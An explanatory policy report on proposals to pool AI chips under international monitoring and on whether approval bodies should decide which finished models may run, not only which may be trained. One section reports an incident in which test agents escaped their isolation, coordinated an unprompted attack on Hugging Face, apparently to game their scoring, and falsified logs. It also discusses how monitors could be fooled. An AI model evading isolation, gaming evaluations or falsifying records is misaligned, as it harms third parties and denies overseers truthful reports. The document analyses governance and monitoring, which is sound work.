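# Who decides which AI models may run on pooled compute: approval of inference and deployment as control over AI services

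## Training, running and releasing models on pooled chips

Under some proposals for international control of artificial intelligence, governments would pool specialised AI chips at declared sites, open the sites to joint monitoring, and let an approval body permit or refuse uses of the chips. These proposals aim mainly at large training runs, which create new models. But whoever controls the chips could also decide which finished models may run on them, and therefore which chatbots, coding assistants and medical tools the public can use. No international pool exists, so the arguments rest on draft agreements, technical studies and what national governments have done.

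### From training run to public service

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The Swiss model Apertus is a good example to follow from start to finish because its makers published more about the process than companies usually do. Two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025.

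Training is the computation that creates a model or changes it by adjusting its weights. The longest stage is usually the first, called pre-training. Software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at what comes next with the real continuation, and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the error. Apertus processed 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) during pre-training, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run for the largest version, with 70 billion weights, lasted about three months and used up to 4,096 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, at once. It took more than 6 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. The chips in such a run must keep exchanging results, so they sit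 together on a very fast network. Apertus was a modest effort by commercial standards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-training at the leading developers takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Post-training is the further training of an existing model to improve its reasoning, change its behaviour or adapt it to a particular field. It can take far less compute than pre-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another open model that took about 235,000 GPU-hours to pre-train and only about 4,000 to post-train. Researchers at EPFL trained the 70-billion-weight version of Apertus further on medicine, and it scored 6.6 percentage points higher on medical exams than the original, EPFL (2026) reported. Post-training changes the weights, so it counts as training however few chips it uses.

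Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or actions, without changing its weights. Each answer uses chip time, and a model that reasons at length before replying uses more. Inference rarely needs thousands of chips working in sync. While Apertus was training on the Swiss machine's big partition, the centre ran evaluation and inference on a separate partition of older chips.

Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or only inside the company that built it. The decision to deploy requires no chips, but the inference that follows requires them for as long as people use the service. Public AI, which offers Apertus outside Switzerland, set aside more than 115,000 GPU-hours for September 2025, on 20 clusters in at least five countries. At that rate, the service would take over four years to use as many GPU-hours as training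 Apertus did.

A popular product can use more computing to serve its users than to train its models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, serves around a billion people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's computing in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final training runs at about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. If the share was similar in 2025, OpenAI used several times more computing to answer its users than on the final training of its released models.

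The developer of a model and the operator of a service are often different organisations. Apertus is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and run them on suitable hardware. The telecoms company Swisscom offers it inside Switzerland, and a partnership called Current AI has built an experimental chatbot on it, as reported in EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Companies that keep their weights private usually sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers use a model while it stays on the provider's computers. In both arrangements, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains the model, the deployer who serves it and the user who sends it questions. A refusal to allow training affects the developer, but a refusal to let a model run also affects the deployer and the user.

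### What pooling means

Pooled compute is AI chips gathered in declared sites under common monitoring. The fullest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every connected group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents sit in a site declared to an international technical body. That threshold is the computing capacity of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to locate and consolidate their chips. They would then keep a register of chip types, quantities and locations, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require notice and approval.

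Chips would be consolidated because inspectors cannot check chips they cannot find. Current chips lack the security features to report on themselves reliably from a distance, so Scher and colleagues see destroying them as the only feasible alternative to consolidation for now. Better features might make consolidation unnecessary after some years of development. Gathered chips are also easier to switch off if a government breaks the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that fewer countries and data-centre operators have to take part when there are fewer sites, but concedes that centralising chips may not be politically feasible.

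None of this requires governments to own the chips. Under the draft agreement, a large data centre would stay where it is, in private hands, but would be monitored. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers do today. AI companies already use hardware they don't own. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, own very little of the hardware they run on. Pooling changes who may inspect a data centre and who may forbid a use of its chips. Public AI's donated clusters are shared but not pooled in this sense. Software sends each question to whichever country has capacity, and no international inspector monitors the clusters.

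Consolidating chips is a minority idea even among people who want an AI treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals, and only one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, includes it. Four would have an authority approve training runs in advance. The comparison also covers licences for chips, licences for developers or users, and identity checks on customers who rent computing, but it has no category for approving a finished model before it runs. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist.

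### Four questions a reviewer could ask

Suppose that a hospital group takes a medical model built on Apertus and offers it as a chatbot to clinics in Switzerland, Ghana and Indonesia from one monitored site near Zurich. Swissinfo reported that more than 70 per cent of doctors in the countries taking part in Meditron, EPFL's medical AI project, said they already used tools such as ChatGPT in their clinical work. A reviewer at the site could ask four questions about the chatbot, each broader than the last.

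1. Is this job training or inference? With current methods training needs much more traffic between chips, so the reviewer might settle this from the outside, without learning that the job has anything to do with medicine. On most days the answer is inference. In the week when the hospital group retrains the model on new treatment guidelines, the answer is training, and the approval body may want to examine the run.

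2. Which model is running? The reviewer now wants a name and a version, and compares them with an approved-model list, a rule under which monitored chips may run only models that the approval body has admitted. If the medical model is missing from the list, it stops in all three countries.

3. What is it being used for? The same weights can work out a child's dose of antibiotics or help someone grow a dangerous bacterium. To tell these apart, the reviewer needs some view of the questions and answers, or a trustworthy summary of them.

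4. Who is using it? This could mean the hospital group, whose name is on the contract, or the nurse in Accra and the patient beside her. A reviewer who knows the users can treat them differently, for instance by leaving the Swiss clinics connected and cutting off the Indonesian ones.

The first two questions are harder to separate than the list suggests. Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers and the software then adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. Developers also run finished models to write training data for new ones. The wording of the rule adds a second difficulty. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), checks under the draft by Scher and colleagues would confirm that chips are doing only permitted things, such as inference on existing models. If "existing" is taken literally, inspectors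 would have to answer part of the second question, because they can hardly confirm that a model is old without some idea of which model it is.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

The reviewer could be a cloud company rather than an international inspector. Most AI firms rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out already act as intermediaries between their customers and the state. They must report child sexual abuse material and handle personal data according to law, and they keep detailed usage records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea of regulating AI through these companies its present form. It compares them with banks, which check who their customers are and look into suspicious payments, and with airlines, which can refuse boarding. It proposes that cloud companies secure models against theft, keep records, verify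 what customers are doing, and enforce rules by withdrawing service. The paper focuses on frontier developers and very large workloads, and much of the discussion concerns training, but one of its examples of enforcement is refusing to deploy an unlicensed model.

Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a cloud company could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference, and could probably verify who its big customers were. They found that it could not yet act against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. So the weak form of the fourth question, which covers only the customer named on the contract, was easier to answer than the second. In the medical chatbot example, the cloud company would know about the hospital group but not the nurse.

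Ansari argues that the same companies could play this role for inference, though under different conditions. A training customer is large, identifiable and committed for months, whereas inference consists of many small requests, many of them generated by other programs, and monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy. The cloud company may also have more control over a running model than the developer does. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are also sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on chips that the developer may not operate.

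### From making AI to using it

An approval body that asks only whether a job is training decides how AI gets made. If it refuses the hospital group's retraining run, the clinics lose an improvement but keep their existing chatbot. The most important change comes when the body asks which model is running, because it then decides which AI services people can have. A refusal takes the chatbot away, and under an approved-model list, a delayed decision has the same effect until it is made. Updates would need rulings too. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes a release that builds on the first model and adds an understanding of images and sound, and someone would have to decide whether that is the model already on the list or a new one.

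Existing compute thresholds mostly do not regulate inference. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and Ansari finds that this threshold and its American and British counterparts impose no duties on inference. Governments can also act on models without a pool of chips, as the United States did when it held back AI models in June 2026.

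A pool set up to police training could also end up controlling AI services without anyone having argued that it should. Rival governments may not trust the tests that separate training from inference. In that case, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), they could demand full visibility into which workloads run or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Inspectors who can see every workload have most of what they need to enforce a list of approved models.

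People who accept some form of pooling disagree about how far an approval body should go. Some want it to review training but leave existing models free to run, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Others want it to approve each model before anyone may run it. Critics concerned with free speech argue that approving models amounts to licensing expression. Critics concerned with competition expect approval to protect established AI companies from their rivals. Defenders of national sovereignty want each state to decide for its own population. All of these positions depend on how much inspectors could learn about a running model and how much of the world's AI use would pass through the monitored sites.

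## The case for approving training and leaving existing models free to run

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is also the most detailed plan for controlling training while letting people keep the models they have. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades for researchers to learn how to build such AI safely, and they would hold off its development until then. They see creating a more capable model as the dangerous step. They worry less about running existing models, which the draft mostly leaves unrestricted.

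The proposal has changed little since. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026), posted in May, gives the same limits and institutions. So does the conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026. In August, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) still treated the same three thresholds as central to the proposal. MIRI's list of its governance team's publications runs to September 2026 and includes several follow-up studies but no new draft.

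### What the draft limits

The draft measures a training run by its total FLOP. Anyone may train below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without approval. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a run needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it. The draft bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Any further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training.

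These limits are low by current standards. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and estimates that a training run at the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling would cost around a million dollars. Apertus would also exceed the ceiling, at about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, based on its 70 billion weights, 15 trillion training tokens and the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for every token. Under the draft, the Swiss universities could keep running Apertus but could not train it from scratch again.

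The hospital group that built a medical chatbot on Apertus would have more room to train. By the same rule of thumb, each token of further training takes 420 billion operations, so the group could train on about 24 billion tokens before it needed approval and about 240 billion before it reached the ban. A week's new treatment guidelines would contain far fewer tokens than either limit. The owner of a larger model would reach both limits after fewer tokens, because each token takes more operations.

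MIRI would rather limit models' abilities than the computing used to train them. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and MIRI argues that by then it may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts. FLOP is a crude measure because better data or algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing. MIRI calls its ceiling a gamble that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is too little to make a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a run at the ceiling would match one 27 times larger today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

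The technical body that administers the agreement may authorise training, even above the ceiling, for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

### Why 16 chips

Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must sit in declared sites so that the training limits can be enforced. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, and about twice as many in a coarser 8-bit format that developers can also use for training. Chips spend part of any run waiting for data, so the authors assume that half of the 8-bit capacity is used. Each chip then performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that rate, 10<sup>22</sup> operations take roughly 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

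| Training run | Time on 16 H100s | Rule above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 7.3 days | Approval and monitoring |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 73 days | Ban on post-training |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 years | Ban on all training |

All these times double with the 16-bit format. So the owner of a small undeclared cluster could reach the monitored range within a week or two, but would have to run it without interruption for at least two years to reach the general ban. MIRI notes that a run of that length would be unprecedented and that somebody might detect it. The draft also forbids owners to link several small clusters to get around the limit.

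The post-training ban is much harder to enforce. A small company could realistically reach the limit on modifying an existing model by running 16 chips for ten weeks. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters this small. The technical body could lower the chip limit, perhaps to the eight H100-equivalents mentioned in the commentary on the draft, but smaller clusters are even harder to find.

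### Who approves a run

An Executive Council, made up initially of the United States and China, sets policy by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and proposes changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director-general can change a threshold alone for up to 30 days.

Suppose ETH Zurich wanted to train a new model with about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the computing that went into Apertus. Switzerland would have to report the run beforehand, hand over the training code, give the technical body supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would come to the data centre and check the code. Both would have to approve the run in writing. Once the run began, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and could halt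 the run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

Either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes, and the article on training does not limit the grounds for doing so. Switzerland could open a dispute, but the Executive Council would decide it, and the Council can act only if both members agree. The government whose inspector refused could therefore block any reversal.

Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of authority by arguing that no agreement can work without the two countries, where most frontier development takes place, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Other states with leverage over AI development might join the Council later.

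### Why existing models keep running

The draft requires no approval for models that already exist. MIRI confirms that people could keep using them even if they were trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the commentary gives existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate service.

The simplest reason to leave existing models free to run is that people would keep their benefits. The authors considered destroying AI chips. They estimated that a government that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, giving other countries time to respond. They chose to keep the chips because they think inspectors can monitor them, and because destroying them would mean losing a great deal of useful AI.

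Keeping services running also gives governments a reason to join the coalition. Member states may operate large clusters under supervision, while states outside it get no chips from the coalition. The commentary compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's system, under which countries without nuclear weapons can have nuclear materials and facilities if they accept inspections.

The third reason is that, according to Scher and colleagues, controls on inference would require more invasive measures than their framework contains. They explain in the commentary that inspectors can more easily verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous, and they say it is unclear how hard checking existing models would be. Developers had also already released the weights of many large models, and inspectors cannot stop people from using copies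 they have downloaded.

The case for leaving existing models free to run assumes that they are safe enough, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They write that governments must control inference as well as training if developers have already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or one that could do much of the work of AI research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously have that research ability. A few months later, MIRI still believed that the leading models were not dangerous in the relevant sense, but it noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

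That judgement is over a year old, and models have become far more capable since. The draft would protect every model that exists on the day the agreement takes effect, not only those of 2025, and MIRI imagined that day would come one or two years after publication. A company that expected the agreement would have good reason to finish its largest training run first, so that the result counted as an existing model. The technical body may test models trained under the agreement, but the article on testing does not cover older models that nobody retrains, which would probably include the most powerful in the world. The protection for existing models is the weakest part of the position, and it becomes harder to defend the longer governments take to agree.

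### How training approval reaches later services

Existing services would also become outdated without further training. A chatbot needs it to learn about new drugs or programming languages, or to correct a persistent fault, and a large enough update would need the inspectors' consent. A new general-purpose model would almost always need consent, because the threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is about one six-hundredth of the computing used to train Apertus. The approval body would thus decide which successors could exist, and so shape the whole market without ordering any service to close. Ten years into the agreement, people would be choosing among models from before it began, modest updates of those models, small new ones and whatever the inspectors had allowed.

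Users keep their existing service when a training run is refused, so the power to approve training, which controls services only indirectly, does less immediate harm than the power to approve running models. But the difference shrinks as existing models become outdated, and it matters little to a company that doesn't have one.

The draft is also unclear about how much updating it allows. Its definitions set limits for each run, without specifying whether successive runs on the same model count together. If they count separately, a developer could change an old model a great deal through many runs that each stay below the threshold. MIRI acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP need to be defined more precisely.

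Providers can improve a service without training, for instance by finding better ways for a model to work through a problem before it answers. The commentary says that the research ban would have to cover new algorithms for inference. However, one of the draft's definitions excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as better prompts, from the methods used to create frontier models. If the commentary prevailed, the operator of an old model might be free to run it but forbidden to develop better ways of running it. Scher and colleagues name the growing use of computing for inference as an early sign that limits on training may not hold back AI abilities for long.

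The freedom to run an existing model also depends on inspection. MIRI states without qualification that if the technical body decides it cannot verify what a site's chips are doing, the facility must shut down, even if the operator has done nothing wrong. The technical body may also slow the connections between chips or cap their speed, so that the chips can run models but not train them. In the medical chatbot example, clinics in three countries could lose their service because officials had not found an acceptable way to inspect one building near Zurich. The United States or China could presumably veto a decision to close one of its own sites, but Switzerland has no veto.

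Countries outside the agreement would have even less security. The articles deny them AI chips, and the commentary gives negotiators the option of also stopping them from renting chips remotely or using models through APIs, though no article requires this. MIRI argues elsewhere that a coalition in control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can restrain countries that refuse to join. If Indonesia stayed out and the members chose this option, its clinics could lose the medical chatbot even though the model was old, the chips were under inspection and nobody objected to its medical use. The members would be using a system they had built to control training to decide who may use a service.

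The draft does not include a list of approved models, although its AI Technique Whitelist sounds similar. The whitelist covers permitted training methods, such as model designs and ways of preparing data. A run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use only these methods, and inspectors check the training code against the list before the run starts. MIRI expects the list to include algorithms that predate the agreement and exclude later ones. Two hospitals could train different models with the same permitted technique and both pass the check, whereas an approved-model list would need a separate entry for each model before it could run.

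Without such a list, the draft has a gap. A company could secretly train a model beyond the ceiling and then serve it from a declared site. Inspectors who check only for training would see ordinary inference and have no reason to object. The draft says that verification should detect prohibited activities "such as" large-scale training, and member states might read those words to cover running an illegally trained model. Even then, inspectors would have to find out which model was running.

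### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure, monitors training and tracks researchers. But they think the present course is far more dangerous. They argue that a private company will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight, and that if the system obeys its makers, between one and ten people could gain economic, military or technological power that nobody could challenge. A halt would leave time to build institutions that prevent this. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also argue that multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

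The comparison is persuasive to a reader who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it distant or impossible will see new state powers and little in return. Even on the authors' assumptions, the comparison is weaker than it seems. A small group could rule through a superintelligence only if the system did what the group wanted, and the authors believe that developers are not on track to achieve that. They consider extinction the greater danger, and most of their case depends on it. A comparison with the present course also doesn't settle whether a halt needs all the powers in the draft.

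The precedents show that a democratic government can hold such powers, but, as the full text of the draft cautions, they do not show that it uses them effectively.

The proposed safeguards are weak compared with the articles. Multilateral control means, to begin with, control by two governments, one of them a one-party state. Each could use its veto to stop the other from using the technical body against it, but the vetoes would not protect a third country from a decision both governments supported, or citizens from their own government, which would enforce the rules at home. Under the draft, inspectors must protect confidential information, but the technical body must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. As for transparency, MIRI describes the details of model tests as secret by default. The director-general may release them only to reduce the chance that AI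 causes human extinction.

The freedom to run existing models is a better protection. The agreement would give no official the authority to decide which of these models people use or what they may ask them, so a government that wanted to censor chatbots would gain no new legal power. The government would, however, gain a register of every large cluster in the country, inspectors in the buildings and perhaps a way to switch off the chips remotely.

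The legal limit would also be easy to change. Amendments take effect when the members of the Executive Council agree on them. Other states can make recommendations, which the Council may ignore. If the United States and China were still the Council's only members, they could agree to add an approved-model list for every member country. A country that objected could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to send its large chip clusters abroad or make them permanently unusable.

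## The case for approving which models may run

Scher and colleagues would leave existing models free to run unless a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could do much of the work of AI research. People who want a body to approve which models may run think that models like these already exist or soon will. They add that giving a model more computing power can make it more capable even after its training ends. Each of these arguments leads to a different rule, and a government could accept one and reject the others.

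### Harm while a model runs

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with access to tools, so that it can carry out a long task by itself. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack without being told to. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI's software would score them. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, spent six days at OpenAI and read over a thousand transcripts, though it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents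 that it describes as often unreliable.

The models already existed, and the harm came from running them. An approval body that reviewed only training could have stopped OpenAI from creating them, but after that it would have had no authority over whether they ran.

Harm can also come from users. Anthony Aguirre is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he points out that someone who wants a new chemical weapon can already hire chemists, but needs a lot of money and must persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable and obedient model would remove both obstacles. Aguirre thinks improved versions of today's safeguards may be enough to prevent this while developers control access, but that users can probably remove the safeguards from models released for modification.

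One possible rule would let developers deploy powerful models widely only after somebody has evaluated the risks and found them manageable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a rule that rival states might want to verify, but does not argue for any particular rule. A developer would test, for instance, how much a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk was too high, the developer would have to reduce it and pass further tests before large-scale deployment. States could also require filters on what users type and checks on what the model produces, with stricter measures for riskier models.

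They limit their study to deployments that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Covering smaller deployments would mean intruding on modest clusters and even consumer hardware, and they see some benefit in keeping governments out of those. They also concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when it isn't run at scale. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, so a rule limited to large deployments lasting months could easily have missed it. A rule that covered only public products would also have missed part of it, because one of the models was internal to OpenAI. Baker and colleagues warn that checks on public products would not reveal hidden uses such as cyberattacks, disinformation or unsafe research.

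Even a rule that no model could run anywhere without approval would have to let unapproved models run in tests, because an approval body would need the results before it could decide. The attack began in that kind of test, when OpenAI was running its agents to find out how dangerous they were. So the incident is a better argument for rules about how developers run capable agents, including internally, than for a list of approved models. Such rules could cover how developers isolate agents, which tools they provide and who monitors them. The incident gives no reason to review a model that only translates text, because it has no tools and takes no actions.

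### More ability from the same weights

METR found that the agents at Hugging Face together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The gain came from running many copies in contact with one another, without a new training run. Because this was a single episode and not a controlled comparison, it doesn't show how much ability each extra hour of chip time adds.

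Operators can add computing at inference by letting a model reason for longer, so that it works through intermediate steps and has a chance to correct its mistakes. They can also give it tools and a memory, or let it try the same problem many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time would therefore have about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

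Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. Programmers can test code and mathematicians can check a proof with software, but there is no such test for choosing the best of 100 translations of a poem. Repetition also doesn't help with a problem the model can never solve. The method therefore helps most in fields such as programming and hacking, where success is easy to check and the model already has some skill.

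Ansari argues that these techniques undermine rules based on training compute. A developer can get around a threshold by modifying a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding one, but all of these involve some training, while extra inference needs none. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the operator uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, but the draft agreement sets its ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the figures are roughly right, a legal model with enough chip time could match one trained with 100 times the legal limit.

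Aguirre would respond by limiting the computation itself. He proposes capping the total that goes into a model's output, including its training, at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and the speed at which an AI system runs at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. By his estimate, 1,000 H100 chips doing inference reach about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, so the speed limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. The caps are a backstop against superintelligence, meant to stop AI systems from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly. They would not affect ordinary services built on small models.

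A limit on computation is attractive because officials would not have to judge any model, topic or user, but they would still have to decide what counts as one system. Aguirre's definition includes every computation that could have changed a given output. Agents that exchange messages would therefore count together, while two strangers who ask a chatbot unrelated questions would not. But for a model in steady use, his simpler approximation is the speed of the whole cluster that serves it, which would combine the computation for all the strangers. A popular chatbot could then exceed a limit intended for a single enormous system.

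The caps could also give someone a great deal of power. One method Aguirre describes is metering, in which chips perform a small amount of inference and then need fresh permission to continue. Whoever grants permission can withhold it for any reason, which would switch the model off. By default this would be the company that sells the chips, though Aguirre suggests that several parties could share the decision. He acknowledges that at the national level the scheme looks much like a nationalisation of computing. He also expects faster chips and better algorithms to make the caps harder to maintain, and says better algorithms may make them irrelevant.

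This argument supports reviewing models that are already capable and have large computing budgets, but not every model. A translation model given more chip time becomes at best a better translator. The argument also counts against exempting a model merely because it was cheap to train, since a small model can be part of a powerful system.

### When running a model amounts to research

A training limit stops working if researchers keep finding better ways to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, within three years, better methods would make a training run as effective as one 27 times larger with current methods, or 729 times larger if AI models doubled the pace of research. The draft therefore restricts such research too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, the draft's first author, guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort in the field to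 between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That guess covers only human effort, and a ban on human research achieves much less if existing models can do the research and anyone may run them.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models obviously had this ability. OpenAI has since measured how its agents speed up its research, in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Working without human help, the agents in October completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code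 to run and serve models.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) notes that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development, although some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

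The 2025 judgement is therefore out of date, because agents that finish nearly half of such tasks unaided are doing some AI research. Whether they do "much of the work" depends on how one weighs a few hours of programming against choosing what to study. The success rate for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so a treaty that left all existing models free to run would probably allow models that are better at AI research than the ones OpenAI measured in October.

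The argument would be weaker if research depended mainly on large experiments, which the training rules already cover. The evidence is mixed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The draft would not require anyone to declare a cluster that small. But people in the industry say that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations help only at scale. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of chips slows research. If it slows research severely, AI systems working nonstop as researchers would mostly produce ideas they could not test.

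The same paper lists 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research, and two of them would control models in use. With content monitoring, software would scan a model's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools, for signs of banned research. The hospital group's medical chatbot could then stay online, and human inspectors would see a conversation only if the software flagged it. The other method, approved models, would let chips run only models that cannot do such research. Of the five methods for monitored chips, the paper gives content monitoring the second-highest priority and approved models the lowest, though it leaves out the least promising methods. The closest precedent it cites for approved models is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

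Content monitoring can also fail, because users or models can disguise research as something else. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. A monitor that relied on such records could be fooled. Monitoring also misses anything run on unmonitored chips, and because inference needs so few chips, inspectors would have to monitor nearly all chips to be confident.

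*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* observes that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of human researchers. This is a fair point about AI agents working alone in a laboratory, but it is much less convincing for a chatbot used by patients and nurses, because the monitoring software would read what they wrote.

A third approach restricts AI research without approving or rejecting individual models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use their chips and limit the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent of the company's computing serves customers. The limits would apply to a model when the company's own staff used it for research, but not when it answered the public's questions. Dean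 and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

The research argument therefore supports controlling models that can do research, or only their use for research. The argument is stronger if the agreement also bans human researchers from advancing AI, since letting models continue that work would make little sense. If human research is still legal, the main concern is that models would speed up AI development, and a limit like the one Dean and Larsen propose would address that with less disruption to everyone else.

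### Approved lists, banned lists and automatic approval

An approval body could keep a list of permitted models or a list of banned ones. It could also automatically approve models below some level of capability and examine only the rest.

Suppose a university in Ghana has built a small model that translates between Twi and English for clinics, and a large American company has built an agent that can write and run software for a day without supervision. Both want to use monitored chips near Zurich.

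| Rule | Translation model | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-model list | Waits for a decision | Waits for a decision |
| List of banned models | Runs at once | Runs at once, unless the body later bans it |
| Automatic approval below a capability level | Runs after a brief check | Waits for a full review |

The approved-model list is the most cautious option. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* leans towards it because nobody can reliably show that a model is unable to do banned research. Officials who cannot recognise every dangerous model can still keep unfamiliar ones off until they have examined them. But this also means that people must wait for the translation model, even though nobody suspects it of being dangerous. If the model mistranslated the dose of a common drug, the university could correct the fault with an hour of training, but the corrected model would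 have different weights and might need a new entry on the list. The clinics would then have to use the faulty version or none until the approval body ruled.

However, governments could draw up a list of approved models without judging how dangerous each one is. They could admit every model that existed on the day the agreement took effect, and every later model whose training was legal. This would close the gap that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves for secretly trained models, which would not be on the list. But every powerful model that already existed would be, so the list would not limit those models' ability to do research or cause harm.

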